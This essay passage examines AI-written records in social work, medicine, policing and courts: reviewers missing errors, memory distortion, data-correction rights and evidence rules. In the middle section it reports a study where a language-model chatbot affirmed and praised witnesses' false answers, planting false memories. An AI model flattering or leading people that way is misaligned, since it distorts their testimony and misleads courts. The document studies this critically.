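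Courts also use care records to decide where children should live. Bruff regards it as an open question how much weight a court should give to an AI-written record compared with one a social worker wrote by hand. For now, some councils forbid the tools in statutory work, and some police forces have banned them from meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy.

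People who grew up in care often ask for their records as adults, to understand what happened to them or to seek redress. Morgan believes that the more detailed AI-assisted records will serve them better. They may if the detail is accurate, but few adults can check a record of what they told a social worker as young children.

### What carers thought

Meers and colleagues surveyed 1,127 carers in England about these tools and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each read about Alex, who becomes tearful during a needs assessment at home. In one version the social worker types notes, in another the social worker checks and corrects a summary written by AI, and in the third the social worker uses the AI summary without checking it. The carers said whether they agreed with nine statements about the fairness of the process. For four of these statements, the table gives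 the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Typed notes | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 53 | 27 | −17 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 53 | 15 | −3 |
| Gave Alex sufficient control | 18 | 6 | −44 |

The carers mostly accepted AI notes if somebody checked them. The checked AI summary did not score significantly differently from typed notes on six of the nine statements, but it scored worse on privacy and on treating Alex as a person. The sample wasn't representative of the public. The scenario also described an ideal check, in which the social worker makes sure the summary "accurately reflected what was discussed", and carers weren't asked about a quicker one, such as a two-minute skim.

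Control scored poorly even for typed notes, and in none of the versions does Alex see what the social worker has written. Many of the carers who were broadly favourable thought the person should receive the summary and be able to correct it, and one said this should happen automatically. Another worried that if a person changed their mind, the software would record only their first answer. Researchers at the University of Oxford are trying something close to the carers' suggestion. In their study, groups of patients and GPs review recordings and compare the AI summaries with the GPs' notes.

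### The right to correct a record

Many patients in England and the United States can read some of their doctor's notes online, and they can ask for notes they can't see there. Article 15 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, including any recording of their voice that the organisation still has. Organisations normally have a month to respond, and they can withhold some health and social work records if disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm.

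Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. The EU's GDPR has the same right. The right to have incomplete data completed matters here because many of the errors in AI notes are omissions. Other articles let a person ask the organisation to restrict its use of the data while it checks a disputed fact. They also require the organisation to tell others who received the data about a correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In principle, a correction should therefore reach later documents that repeat the error.

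British law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A note that a client spoke of suicide is incorrect if she didn't. "Limited insight" is harder to challenge because it is an opinion, and the file may accurately record that the social worker held it. The man could argue that the social worker never held that opinion and that the software wrote the phrase. He would need the recording or the first draft to prove this, and these tools often keep the transcript only temporarily.

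Papers already before a court are even harder to change. In *Re A, B, C, D*, a 2026 family case, a friend of the mother asked the court to destroy all her personal data in the case papers. The council and the children's guardian strongly opposed this, and the judge had to consider data protection law's exemption for judicial work.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets patients ask a provider to amend their record. The provider has 60 days to act, which it can extend once by 30 days, and can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the provider must include whenever it discloses the disputed passage. HIPAA doesn't cover most social services.

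These rights depend on the person asking, and neither law requires anyone to show them the note before acting on it. A patient who doesn't know that her aspirin allergy is missing from the note has no reason to ask. Although a statement of disagreement must accompany the record, a model that later summarises the file may still leave it out.

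## Whether reviewers and witnesses notice the changes

Nearly every institution that uses these tools relies on a person to catch the mistakes. An officer signs the draft police report, a doctor edits the draft note, and the Home Office expects its caseworkers to read the whole interview. Whether that works depends partly on what the person can compare the draft with, and partly on whether they suspect a mistake. If a witness checks her own statement, reading a mistake in it can also change what she remembers.

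### What a checker has to do

An omission is harder for a checker to notice than an unsupported addition, because the missing words are not there to question. If a draft adds "She heard him slam the door", the checker can see the sentence and ask where it came from.

| Error in the draft | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Changed detail or lost hedge ("10 p.m." for "about ten, I think") | Find the passage and compare the wording |
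| Words credited to the wrong person | Find the passage and listen to the voices, since the transcript may contain the same mistake |
| Unsupported addition | Search the whole recording for anything that supports the sentence |
| Omission | Go through the whole recording, pick out what matters and look for each point in the draft |

Proofreading the draft does none of this. An officer or doctor who was present can also rely on memory, but may have forgotten the minor points the draft leaves out.

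In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers rather than people, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the altered papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A caseworker who reads only the summary has much the same difficulty noticing what was left out.

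Omissions may also be more common than hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper, cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. The omission rate was 3.45% and the hallucination rate was 1.47%.

### Why a fluent draft lowers suspicion

Even diligent reviewers can develop automation bias, or too much trust in a computer's output. A caseworker who has read forty accurate summaries has some reason to expect the next one to be accurate, and will probably check it less closely. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a 2026 paper about AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, warns that clinical reviewers tend to scrutinise AI output less and perform worse under real working pressure.

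Readers also tend to take good writing as a sign of care. An officer's note full of half-sentences prompts questions, but a language model writes just as smoothly when the source doesn't support the text. In the relay experiment on artificial sweeteners, readers even trusted some texts more after the chain had added made-up evidence.

Some of the American public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect than wrong citations. One described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case that doesn't support it. The lawyer would have to read the case to discover this, just as a caseworker would have to check a summary against the transcript.

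According to Techdirt, the frog in the Heber City police report came from *The Princess and the Frog*, a film playing in the background. If a crime drama had been playing instead, the same fault could have put a believable threat in the report.

### Experiments with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors correct AI drafts before sending them, in an experiment summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each one was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

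The experiment was small, and doctors might take more care with a real patient. It also didn't measure how many mistakes they would have made if they had written the replies themselves. But a miss rate of two thirds would make review a weak safeguard, because

faulty documents after review = faulty documents before review × share missed

If caseworkers missed faulty asylum summaries at that rate, their checks would reduce the share of faulty summaries only from 22%, the share that failed the Home Office's first review, to about 15%. Caseworkers may well do better or worse than these doctors.

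Human review can work much better. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks odd in its sentence, which may make it easier to catch than an error in a smoothly written draft. Editing takes time, and clinicians in one simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft note.

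The best evidence on caseworkers comes from Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

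On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right unaided and about 19% right when shown the wrong suggestion. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% to 30%, although there were only four of these. This drop is fairly clear evidence of automation bias, since most caseworkers could answer those questions without help.

As well as accepting wrong suggestions, the caseworkers rejected many correct ones. Even those whose chatbot was 96–100% accurate got only 76% of their answers right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Years of experience helped only slightly. The caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, so telling them to be more sceptical might only have made them reject more of both.

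The suggestions still raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%, so a tool can improve people's work overall while leading them into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. Gosciak and colleagues had asked the caseworkers in their study not to look anything up. Asylum caseworkers can check the transcript, which should make errors easier to catch if they do.

Reviewers can spot a weakness without acting on it. In an experiment by Adams and colleagues, police supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less complete but still let them through.

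### Reading back and signing

The speaker can catch mistakes that nobody else can. She knows whether "about ten" was a guess, and soon after the interview she may notice a missing detail without searching the recording. Police in England and Wales already rely on this. The witness reads the statement, or the officer reads it aloud, and she can ask for changes before signing.

A signature is weak evidence that the witness caught the errors in her statement. All 15 witnesses in the 2001 recordings signed statements that differed from their interviews, though they may have corrected other errors first. A witness may be tired, trust the officer's wording, or not realise that the difference between "about ten" and "10 p.m." could matter. If she speaks another language, somebody has to translate the statement back into it, and that translation may hide the error or add a new one.

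Experiments on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice, suggest that people can be poor at recognising their own answers. In 2012, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the moral and political statements that people had just rated in a survey. People noticed fewer than half of the switches, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a position they had taken.

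### When a witness adopts the altered version

In the *misinformation effect*, false information received after an event changes someone's memory of it. In a 1974 experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people watched films of car accidents. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave higher speeds than those asked about cars that "hit" each other. A week later, the "smashed into" group was also more likely to remember broken glass, although the film had shown none.

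When a witness reads an incorrect version of her own statement, the false information appears to come from her. In *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, Cochran (2015) showed 180 students a slideshow in which somebody steals a woman's wallet. The students answered ten questions about it on 15-point scales and later reviewed their answers, three of which Cochran had moved by four points. When they answered the questions again, their answers to those three shifted towards the altered versions.

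Half of the students believed that they were reviewing another participant's answers, and their memories shifted more than the other students' did. This is mildly reassuring about reading statements back to witnesses, since people may recognise that a wrong answer isn't the one they gave. It also suggests that letting witnesses read someone else's statement could distort their memory more than letting them read a faulty version of their own.

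Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, used a stronger manipulation. Their 54 participants watched a film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it. The researchers used hidden stickers to alter three answers, then asked the participants to explain the altered answers. For example, someone who had denied that the older kidnapper wore glasses might have to explain why they had said he did. Most participants missed at least some of the changes, and most of those who did later changed their account to match. Only a small minority changed their account in the control condition.

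In other experiments, far fewer people accepted the changes. Stille and colleagues cite one in which witnesses to filmed crimes picked a suspect from photographs, then accepted a switched photograph at most 6% of the time. In another, people accepted only 10% of the changes to their answers about rules they had broken. Witnesses may therefore be quite good at noticing changes to the parts of their accounts that they remember clearly. Earlier research found that minor details are easier to distort than central ones, but a minor detail such as the time of a noise or the colour of a jacket can decide a case.

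Patients may also accept changes to their own accounts. Cochran describes a 2011 study by Merckelbach and colleagues in which people filled in a checklist of 90 psychological symptoms. The researchers raised two of each person's answers, then asked the person to explain them. The 63% who accepted both changes later reported those symptoms as more frequent, straight afterwards and again a week later, while those who noticed a change did not. A patient who reads an exaggerated symptom in an AI-written note and doesn't object might repeat it to the next doctor.

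### Chatbot interviewers and AI-written reports

AI can also influence a witness before there is a statement to check. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of the five was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

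Some participants answered questions in a written survey, others answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third group talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The control group answered no such questions. The researchers then tested everyone's memory and counted how many of the five false details each person accepted.

| Group | False details accepted straight afterwards | A week later |
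|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The language-model chatbot induced the most false memories, but the researchers had told it to agree with participants. When a participant accepted the false detail about the car, the chatbot confirmed the answer, elaborated on it and praised them. A human officer who did that would probably also plant false memories, and the experiment had no human interviewer for comparison. The experiment is good evidence against using an agreeable chatbot with leading questions, but not against every automated interview. The chatbot group's rate of false memories was also over three times the control group's at first but less than twice a week later, because the control group's memories got worse.

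In a later study, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. Reports containing misinformation impaired readers' memory of the incident and changed how they viewed it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

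The researchers also tested two safeguards by having some participants look for errors in the report and some watch body-camera footage. According to the journal abstract, both largely reduced the harm, but *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the team's conference abstract from May, describes the protection as only partial. The participants remembered a written summary rather than an event they had witnessed, so the effect on an officer or victim could be weaker.

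People who have seen the footage may still believe the report over it. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, gave people body-camera footage, an officer's misleading report, or both. According to Discover Magazine's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, the report misled people even when the footage didn't support it. People who identified more with the police relied more on the report. A supervisor who reads the draft before watching the video might likewise see what the draft has led them to expect.

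### Forgetting which words were one's own

An officer who edited an AI draft may have to explain in court, a year later, which details came from memory. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory. In the study, 184 people came up with solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to recall where each idea and sentence had come from.

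| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Remembered the idea's source | Remembered the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

People were worst at remembering the source when the AI had supplied an idea and they had put it into their own words. In those cases they claimed the idea as their own more than half the time, and rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100. They were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

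Zindulka and colleagues explain this with the theory of source monitoring. People judge where a memory came from using clues such as sensory detail or the effort of thinking something up, because they don't store a reliable label with each memory. When those clues are weak, people rely on how familiar or easy the material feels. An officer who really saw a man carrying a bag may remember what the bag looked like, a clue that the participants didn't have for their ideas about plastic waste. The percentages therefore can't be applied directly to police work.

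The pattern still matters for software like Draft One. If the model adds that a man carried a bag and the officer rewrites the sentence, the officer may later remember the bag as something they saw. The optional safeguard that makes officers change 10% to 40% of the words could make this more likely if they reword sentences without checking them.

Active checking reduced the contamination of memory in Spearing and colleagues' experiment, so the ACLU seems too pessimistic in considering this problem unsolvable for officers, even in theory. An officer could also write a short account before seeing the draft. This would at least preserve what they remembered at that point, but it might not protect their memory. Stille and colleagues note that recalling an event immediately made people less susceptible to misinformation in some experiments and more susceptible in others.

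### The case for a prompt read-back

Only the witness can check a statement against what she meant. Reading a faulty statement may alter her memory, which is a reason not to show it to her, but the usual view is that reading it back promptly, with the recording at hand, corrects more errors than it introduces.

The memory research partly supports this reply. Misinformation has more effect when it arrives long after the event and shortly before the memory test. A read-back on the same evening avoids the long delay, while a witness who first sees the statement a year later, outside the courtroom, reads any false details under both conditions. People who notice a change also seem to be largely protected from it, so asking the witness to look for errors should help more than just asking her to sign. An officer could ask, "Did you yourself see him leave?" and play back the passage if the witness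 is unsure.

No experiment has counted how many errors real witnesses correct during a read-back and how many they come to remember as true. Suppose a draft statement contains ten errors, and the witness corrects six, overlooks four and comes to remember two of those four as true. The statement is now much more accurate, but those two errors are harder to discover than before because her testimony will agree with them. Someone could still find them by comparing the statement with the recording.

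Reading a witness's statement back to her soon after the interview is probably worth the risk if the police keep the recording and she knows she is expected to find mistakes. The case is weaker if she gets only a few minutes to read and sign a polished text. When she needs to refresh her memory before a trial, listening to her recorded interview would probably be safer than rereading the statement.

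## Court rules on whose words a statement contains

Courts have rules to keep other people's words out of a witness's testimony. Generally, a witness may testify only about what she knows first-hand, her written statement should be in her own words, and the other side should be able to question her about it. These rules developed with lawyers, police officers and clerks in mind, and some apply to software better than others.

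Suppose a detective records a 40-minute interview with the woman from the doorstep, and a language model turns the recording into a one-page summary. On the recording she says, "I heard a door bang about ten, I think. My sister told me she saw him leave." The summary reads, "The man left at about ten." The man is on trial in an American federal court, and the prosecutor wants to use the summary against him.

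### The summary under the American rules of evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 602 lets a witness testify only about matters within her personal knowledge. The woman can tell the jury about the bang, but she can't testify that the man left, because she didn't see him go. The prosecutor needs the sister to testify to that, but nothing in the summary indicates that there is a sister.

The main obstacle to using the summary itself is the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the present trial that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can question the speaker in front of the jury, though there are many exceptions. Under Rule 805, a court can admit hearsay within hearsay only if every layer fits an exception.

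The sister's remark might fit the hearsay exception for people who describe an event while seeing it, if she called out "He's leaving!" as she watched him go. The woman's account to the detective is much harder to admit, because no exception generally covers what a witness tells the police about an earlier event. If she doesn't testify, the Constitution normally bars the prosecutor from using the account unless she is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine her, as the Supreme Court held in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004).

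If the detective had written the summary, it would add another layer of hearsay, the detective's own statement about what the woman said. Software may add none, because the rules define a statement as something a person asserts. Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, since cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The rule might therefore not cover the step that removed the sister from the account. A judge would probably still exclude the summary, but because of what the two women said rather than how the model changed it.

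Rule 901 sets a fairly low standard for authentication. The prosecutor needs enough evidence for a jury to find that the document is what he claims it is. The detective can easily authenticate the page as "the summary the program made of my interview". Authenticating it as the woman's account requires more evidence, such as testimony from somebody who compared it with the recording.

Rule 901(b)(9) also lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. But a high average accuracy is little help in judging a single document. In the Home Office pilot, 91% of the summaries passed the specialists' check, and a court would still have to know whether the summary before it was among the other 9%. Some critics think the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule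 of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, a memo to the rules committee warned that abolishing the rule could make simpler machine-generated evidence harder to authenticate.

Rule 1002 requires the original when a party wants to prove the content of a writing or recording. It wouldn't stop the detective from describing the conversation from memory, because the detective was there and would be proving the conversation rather than the recording. The model's summary comes entirely from the audio, so a party who offers it to show what the woman said is proving what is on the recording, and should have to produce the recording. But Rule 1004 allows other evidence if the original has been lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed it in bad faith. A police department that routinely deletes its recordings could therefore remove both this objection to the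 summary and the only means of checking it.

Rule 1006 allows a party to use a summary in place of the originals, but only if the originals are admissible and too voluminous for the court to examine conveniently. A party might use it to summarise 300 hours of jail calls. A forty-minute interview is not voluminous, and summarising the woman's inadmissible hearsay doesn't make it admissible. The party must also make the originals available to the other side, which is a sensible condition for any AI summary.

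### When the summary becomes the witness's own statement

Suppose the woman testifies that she never saw the man leave, and the defence wants to know what she told the detective. Once a government witness has testified in a federal criminal case, the Jencks Act of 1957 entitles the defendant to her earlier statements about the subject of her testimony. The Act defines a statement narrowly. Unless the witness made it to a grand jury, it must be either a written statement that she made and signed "or otherwise adopted or approved", or a recording or transcription that is a "substantially verbatim recital" of her words, recorded as she spoke.

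In *Palermo v. United States* (1959), a tax evasion case, government agents interviewed the defendant's accountant for three and a half hours and then wrote a memorandum of about 600 words. The Supreme Court held that the defence had no right to the memorandum under the Act. The Court thought it unfair to attack a witness with a document that was "the product of the investigator's selections, interpretations and interpolations". That phrase also fits language models' errors fairly well, since they include omissions, inferences and unsupported additions. The Court also saw a danger in selective reports of long conversations, even when each selection is accurate.

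At 150 words a minute, the accountant's interview would have run to about 31,500 words, and the agents' memorandum was 2% of that length. A 400-word AI summary of the woman's 40-minute recording would be about 7% of the original length. That is still far from a verbatim recital, so *Palermo* would probably exclude it from the Act. The recording would be covered, as would a reasonably accurate transcript. The defence would therefore receive the more reliable records, but might never learn that the police had been working from a faulty summary. If the summary contained something favourable to the defendant, the prosecutor might have a separate constitutional duty to disclose it.

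The summary can count as the woman's own statement if she approves it. In *Goldberg v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that even a prosecutor's interview notes can count as a witness's statement if she signed, adopted or approved them. In *United States v. Saget* (2004), a federal appeals court similarly held that somebody else's description of what a witness said isn't her prior statement unless she has subscribed to it.

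A read-back therefore has legal as well as practical consequences. If the detective reads out "The man left at about ten" and the woman says "Yeah, that's right", a lawyer can argue that the model's sentence is now hers. This is fair if she considered each sentence, but much less so if she was tired and thought the detective was asking whether the page was roughly correct.

### The stalled Rule 707

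American rule-makers have proposed Rule 707 to cover AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Law360 reported that the rule, as first published, would hold this "machine-generated evidence" to the reliability tests that experts must already meet. For example, the party would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods.

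The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In comments on the proposal, the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. But others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

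In May 2026 the committee recommended no action for now. Furman printed a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, normally requires an expert to explain the system, and requires the party to notify the other side. Even if the committee revives the rule, it is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) scheduled another committee meeting for 15 October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

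Rule 707 probably wouldn't apply to the woman's summary anyway. Reporting what somebody said in an interview doesn't normally take expertise, so a person who did it wouldn't be giving expert testimony. The rule might apply if the model also assessed whether her hesitations suggested that she was lying. But it wouldn't cover a program that merely turned "my sister told me" into a statement of fact, even though the rule's purpose is to test whether AI output is reliable.

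### A witness's own words in England and Wales

English civil courts are less strict, generally admitting hearsay and then deciding how much weight to give it. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a judge can consider whether the evidence is multiple hearsay and whether the original statement was "an edited account". An AI summary of the doorstep interview would be both.

The English rules are stricter about how people write witness statements. Practice Direction 32, which applies in civil courts generally, requires a statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. The statement must also say which parts she knows herself and which she has heard or believes, with the source for those. A witness who knows only from her sister that a man left at about ten would meet this requirement by writing "My sister told me that she saw him leave at about ten", but not by writing "The man left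 at about ten".

Practice Direction 57AC adds requirements for trials in the Business and Property Courts, which hear mainly commercial and property disputes. Since April 2021, a witness there has had to certify that her statement contains only her personal knowledge and recollection, in her own words. If she has a lawyer, the lawyer must certify that the statement complies with the direction. The lawyer may do most of the drafting, but should avoid leading questions, and the content shouldn't go beyond the record or notes of what the witness said. As the law firm Dechert notes, the direction also requires people preparing statements to avoid, as far as possible, anything that might alter a witness's recollection. The direction's guidance recommends as few drafts as practicable, because repeatedly returning to a draft may corrupt memory.

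In *Godwin v Godwin*, decided in April 2026, the High Court in Leeds had to apply these standards to statements prepared with help from ChatGPT. The case concerned what should happen to a dead person's body, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements*. The defendant and his former wife, who had no lawyers in court, disclosed that a "digital assistant" had helped with their statements. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin*, they said they had written the first drafts themselves and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and "presentation", and that it hadn't added, removed or rearranged any words.

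The witnesses couldn't prove this because the original drafts were missing. According to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, the judge also wondered why technically sophisticated people had needed ChatGPT when ordinary spell-checkers existed. The judge couldn't be sure that the words were the witnesses' own and treated their evidence with caution. The judge did not find that ChatGPT had changed anything important, so the witnesses may well have told the truth about how they used it and still lost some credibility.

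### From "rephrasing" to "influence"

In February 2026 a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. It proposed that trial witness statements prepared with a lawyer should carry a declaration that AI hadn't generated their content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Statements for other purposes, such as an application before trial, would need only the name of the lawyer responsible.

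Practice Note SC Gen 23 of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in force since February 2025, contains almost the same list of verbs. It bans the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, and requires each one to state that nobody used it for that purpose. Lawyers may still use AI to summarise transcripts for their own work. In exceptional cases, they can also ask permission to use it for a document attached to a statement.

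The English working group became less certain during the consultation. In an update on 30 June, it noted concerns that AI could reshape evidence "in ways that may not be immediately apparent". But it asked whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination might already be enough, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI*. Local Government Lawyer reported that the group was still considering whether any form of disclosure would help the courts or complicate matters.

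The final report, published on 29 October 2026, kept a declaration but changed it considerably. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that, under the new test, a witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". The working group stressed that its concern was the result rather than the tool.

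| | New South Wales | English interim proposal | English final recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Superseded | Needs a new practice direction |
| Statements covered | Affidavits and witness statements | Trial statements prepared with a lawyer | Statements by witnesses of fact |
| Who makes the declaration | The person giving the evidence | The lawyer | The witness |
| What the declaration denies | AI generated the content | AI generated the content, including by rephrasing it | AI generated or influenced the substantive content |

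A lawyer who signs a statement about, for example, the history of the proceedings wouldn't have to make the declaration unless giving evidence as a witness of fact. The Civil Justice Council made 15 recommendations in its report and rejected a general duty on lawyers to name the AI tools they use (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use in court documents*). It also decided against requiring parties to ask permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*).

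Moving the declaration from the lawyer to the witness seems right, because only the witness knows what she did before she met the lawyer. It would also suit a case like *Godwin*, where no lawyer could have certified anything. But the working group's remit excluded people without lawyers, and the final report recommended only that the Council urgently consider their position.

The word "influenced" is harder to defend. According to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers worry that it could cover even routine preparation and research. Suppose a solicitor uses an AI search tool to find an old email and shows it to a witness, who then remembers a meeting. The AI has influenced the statement in some sense, though the solicitor could have found the same email by hand. When the consultation opened, an expert quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over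 AI use in English litigation* warned that any rules needed to be precise.

However, one reason to use a broad word is that AI can shape evidence without writing any of the statement. Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* describes *R v FGD*, a criminal appeal decided in June 2026, in which a prosecution witness had given material to an AI tool that summarised the witness's recollection and suggested answers to likely questions. The rehearsal came to light only because the witness produced screenshots during cross-examination and the court ordered that the phone be examined. The Court of Appeal held that the rehearsal was coaching, which English law also forbids when a human adviser does it. A witness who prepared this way and then wrote every word of her statement herself could truthfully say that AI hadn't generated or rephrased it.

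A witness can usually say whether AI wrote or changed any of her words, but she often can't know whether it influenced what she remembers. A declaration is of little use if an honest person can't tell whether it is true. The new practice direction could make the test workable by requiring her to say whether AI had suggested any fact, wording or degree of certainty that she then adopted. That would cover the suggested answers in *FGD* but not the search for the email.

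### Whether transcription is administrative

The interim report exempted "administrative uses" of AI, meaning tools that correct spelling or grammar, transcribe speech or help with formatting, and don't generate substantive content. It said transcription seemed unobjectionable. It also acknowledged that no general rule covers whether a lawyer may use automatic transcription for a witness's words, or requires the lawyer to check the transcript.

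The exemption has practical advantages. Transcription preserves much more of a witness's wording than a lawyer's summary does, so discouraging it could make statements worse. If every statement that began with a machine transcript carried a warning, nearly all statements would soon carry one, and judges would stop paying attention to the warnings.

But the distinction depends on what the software is for rather than what it does. Speech recognisers also generate text, and one that invents a phrase or drops a "not" changes the substance of the evidence more than a chatbot that corrects a witness's punctuation. Many products sold for transcription also summarise. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of such tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". A court told only that a social worker had used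 "AI transcription" might not realise that a language model had written the record.

Correcting grammar can also cause problems. "He was stood there, like, ten minutes" might become "He stood there for ten minutes", which is better English but no longer shows that she was estimating. The interim report listed grammar correction among the administrative uses, but said elsewhere that using AI to improve the grammar of a statement under Practice Direction 57AC would appear to go beyond what the direction permits.

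The final report's focus on results should help. Carolino notes that the declaration wouldn't bar any particular tool, and by the same logic no tool should be exempt from it. If a transcription program added a "yes" that reached the signed statement, AI generated part of the statement's substantive content, whatever the program was called. The witness could discover this only by noticing the error herself or checking the recording.

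### What a court can check later

The interim report itself noted that AI-assisted statements could mislead the court if nobody has to keep notes or a recording of what the witness originally said. It didn't propose such a requirement, however, and published accounts of the final recommendations mention no duty to keep recordings.

Two of the 2026 cases suggest how much the earlier material matters. In *Godwin*, the judge could only treat all the evidence cautiously without the first drafts. In *R v Gibson*, the Court of Appeal could be much more specific. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) recounts that a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of an interview with a victim of violence and asked for a statement about the crime's effect on her. The officer asked for "the highest sentence" and a text that would make a judge weep.

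The court called this "deplorable". But the sentencing judge had recognised that the statement was rhetoric, and had relied only on facts the victim had mentioned in the interview, including that the attacker wore a balaclava and that she feared he would kill her. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that Copilot hadn't invented these facts and that the statement hadn't lengthened the 44-month sentence. The interview made it possible to separate her evidence from Copilot's additions, and the prompt showed what the officer had been trying to do.

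The court also said that no police officer should ever prepare a statement "in this way", but it is unclear how broadly this applies. Dolan and Hill, both barristers, read it as a criticism of the officer's corruption of the evidence rather than of AI itself. If they are right, a tool that drafts a neutral statement from an interview, for the witness to correct and sign, could still be lawful, though a cautious police force might prefer to wait for a court to confirm this.

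Cross-examination is a poor substitute for a record of how a statement was produced. julia507's *AI in the family courts* reports that in *M v F*, a family case, lengthy questioning about how a witness had used AI left the judge still unclear about the process, although the full judgment wasn't yet public. The witness may not have known what the program changed.

Even with a duty to keep the audio, the other side in a civil case couldn't listen to it unless the witness's side agreed, because English law normally treats a lawyer's interviews with witnesses as privileged. The recording would still let the lawyer check the statement before certifying it, and would let an honest witness prove, if she chose, that the words were hers. The witnesses in *Godwin* could have shown much the same thing by saving two Word files.

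## Keeping a record of where each sentence came from

A saved recording lets somebody check a witness statement only if they can tell that the file is the original and can find the passage behind each sentence. Digital signatures help with the first and source links with the second, but neither can establish that the witness told the truth.

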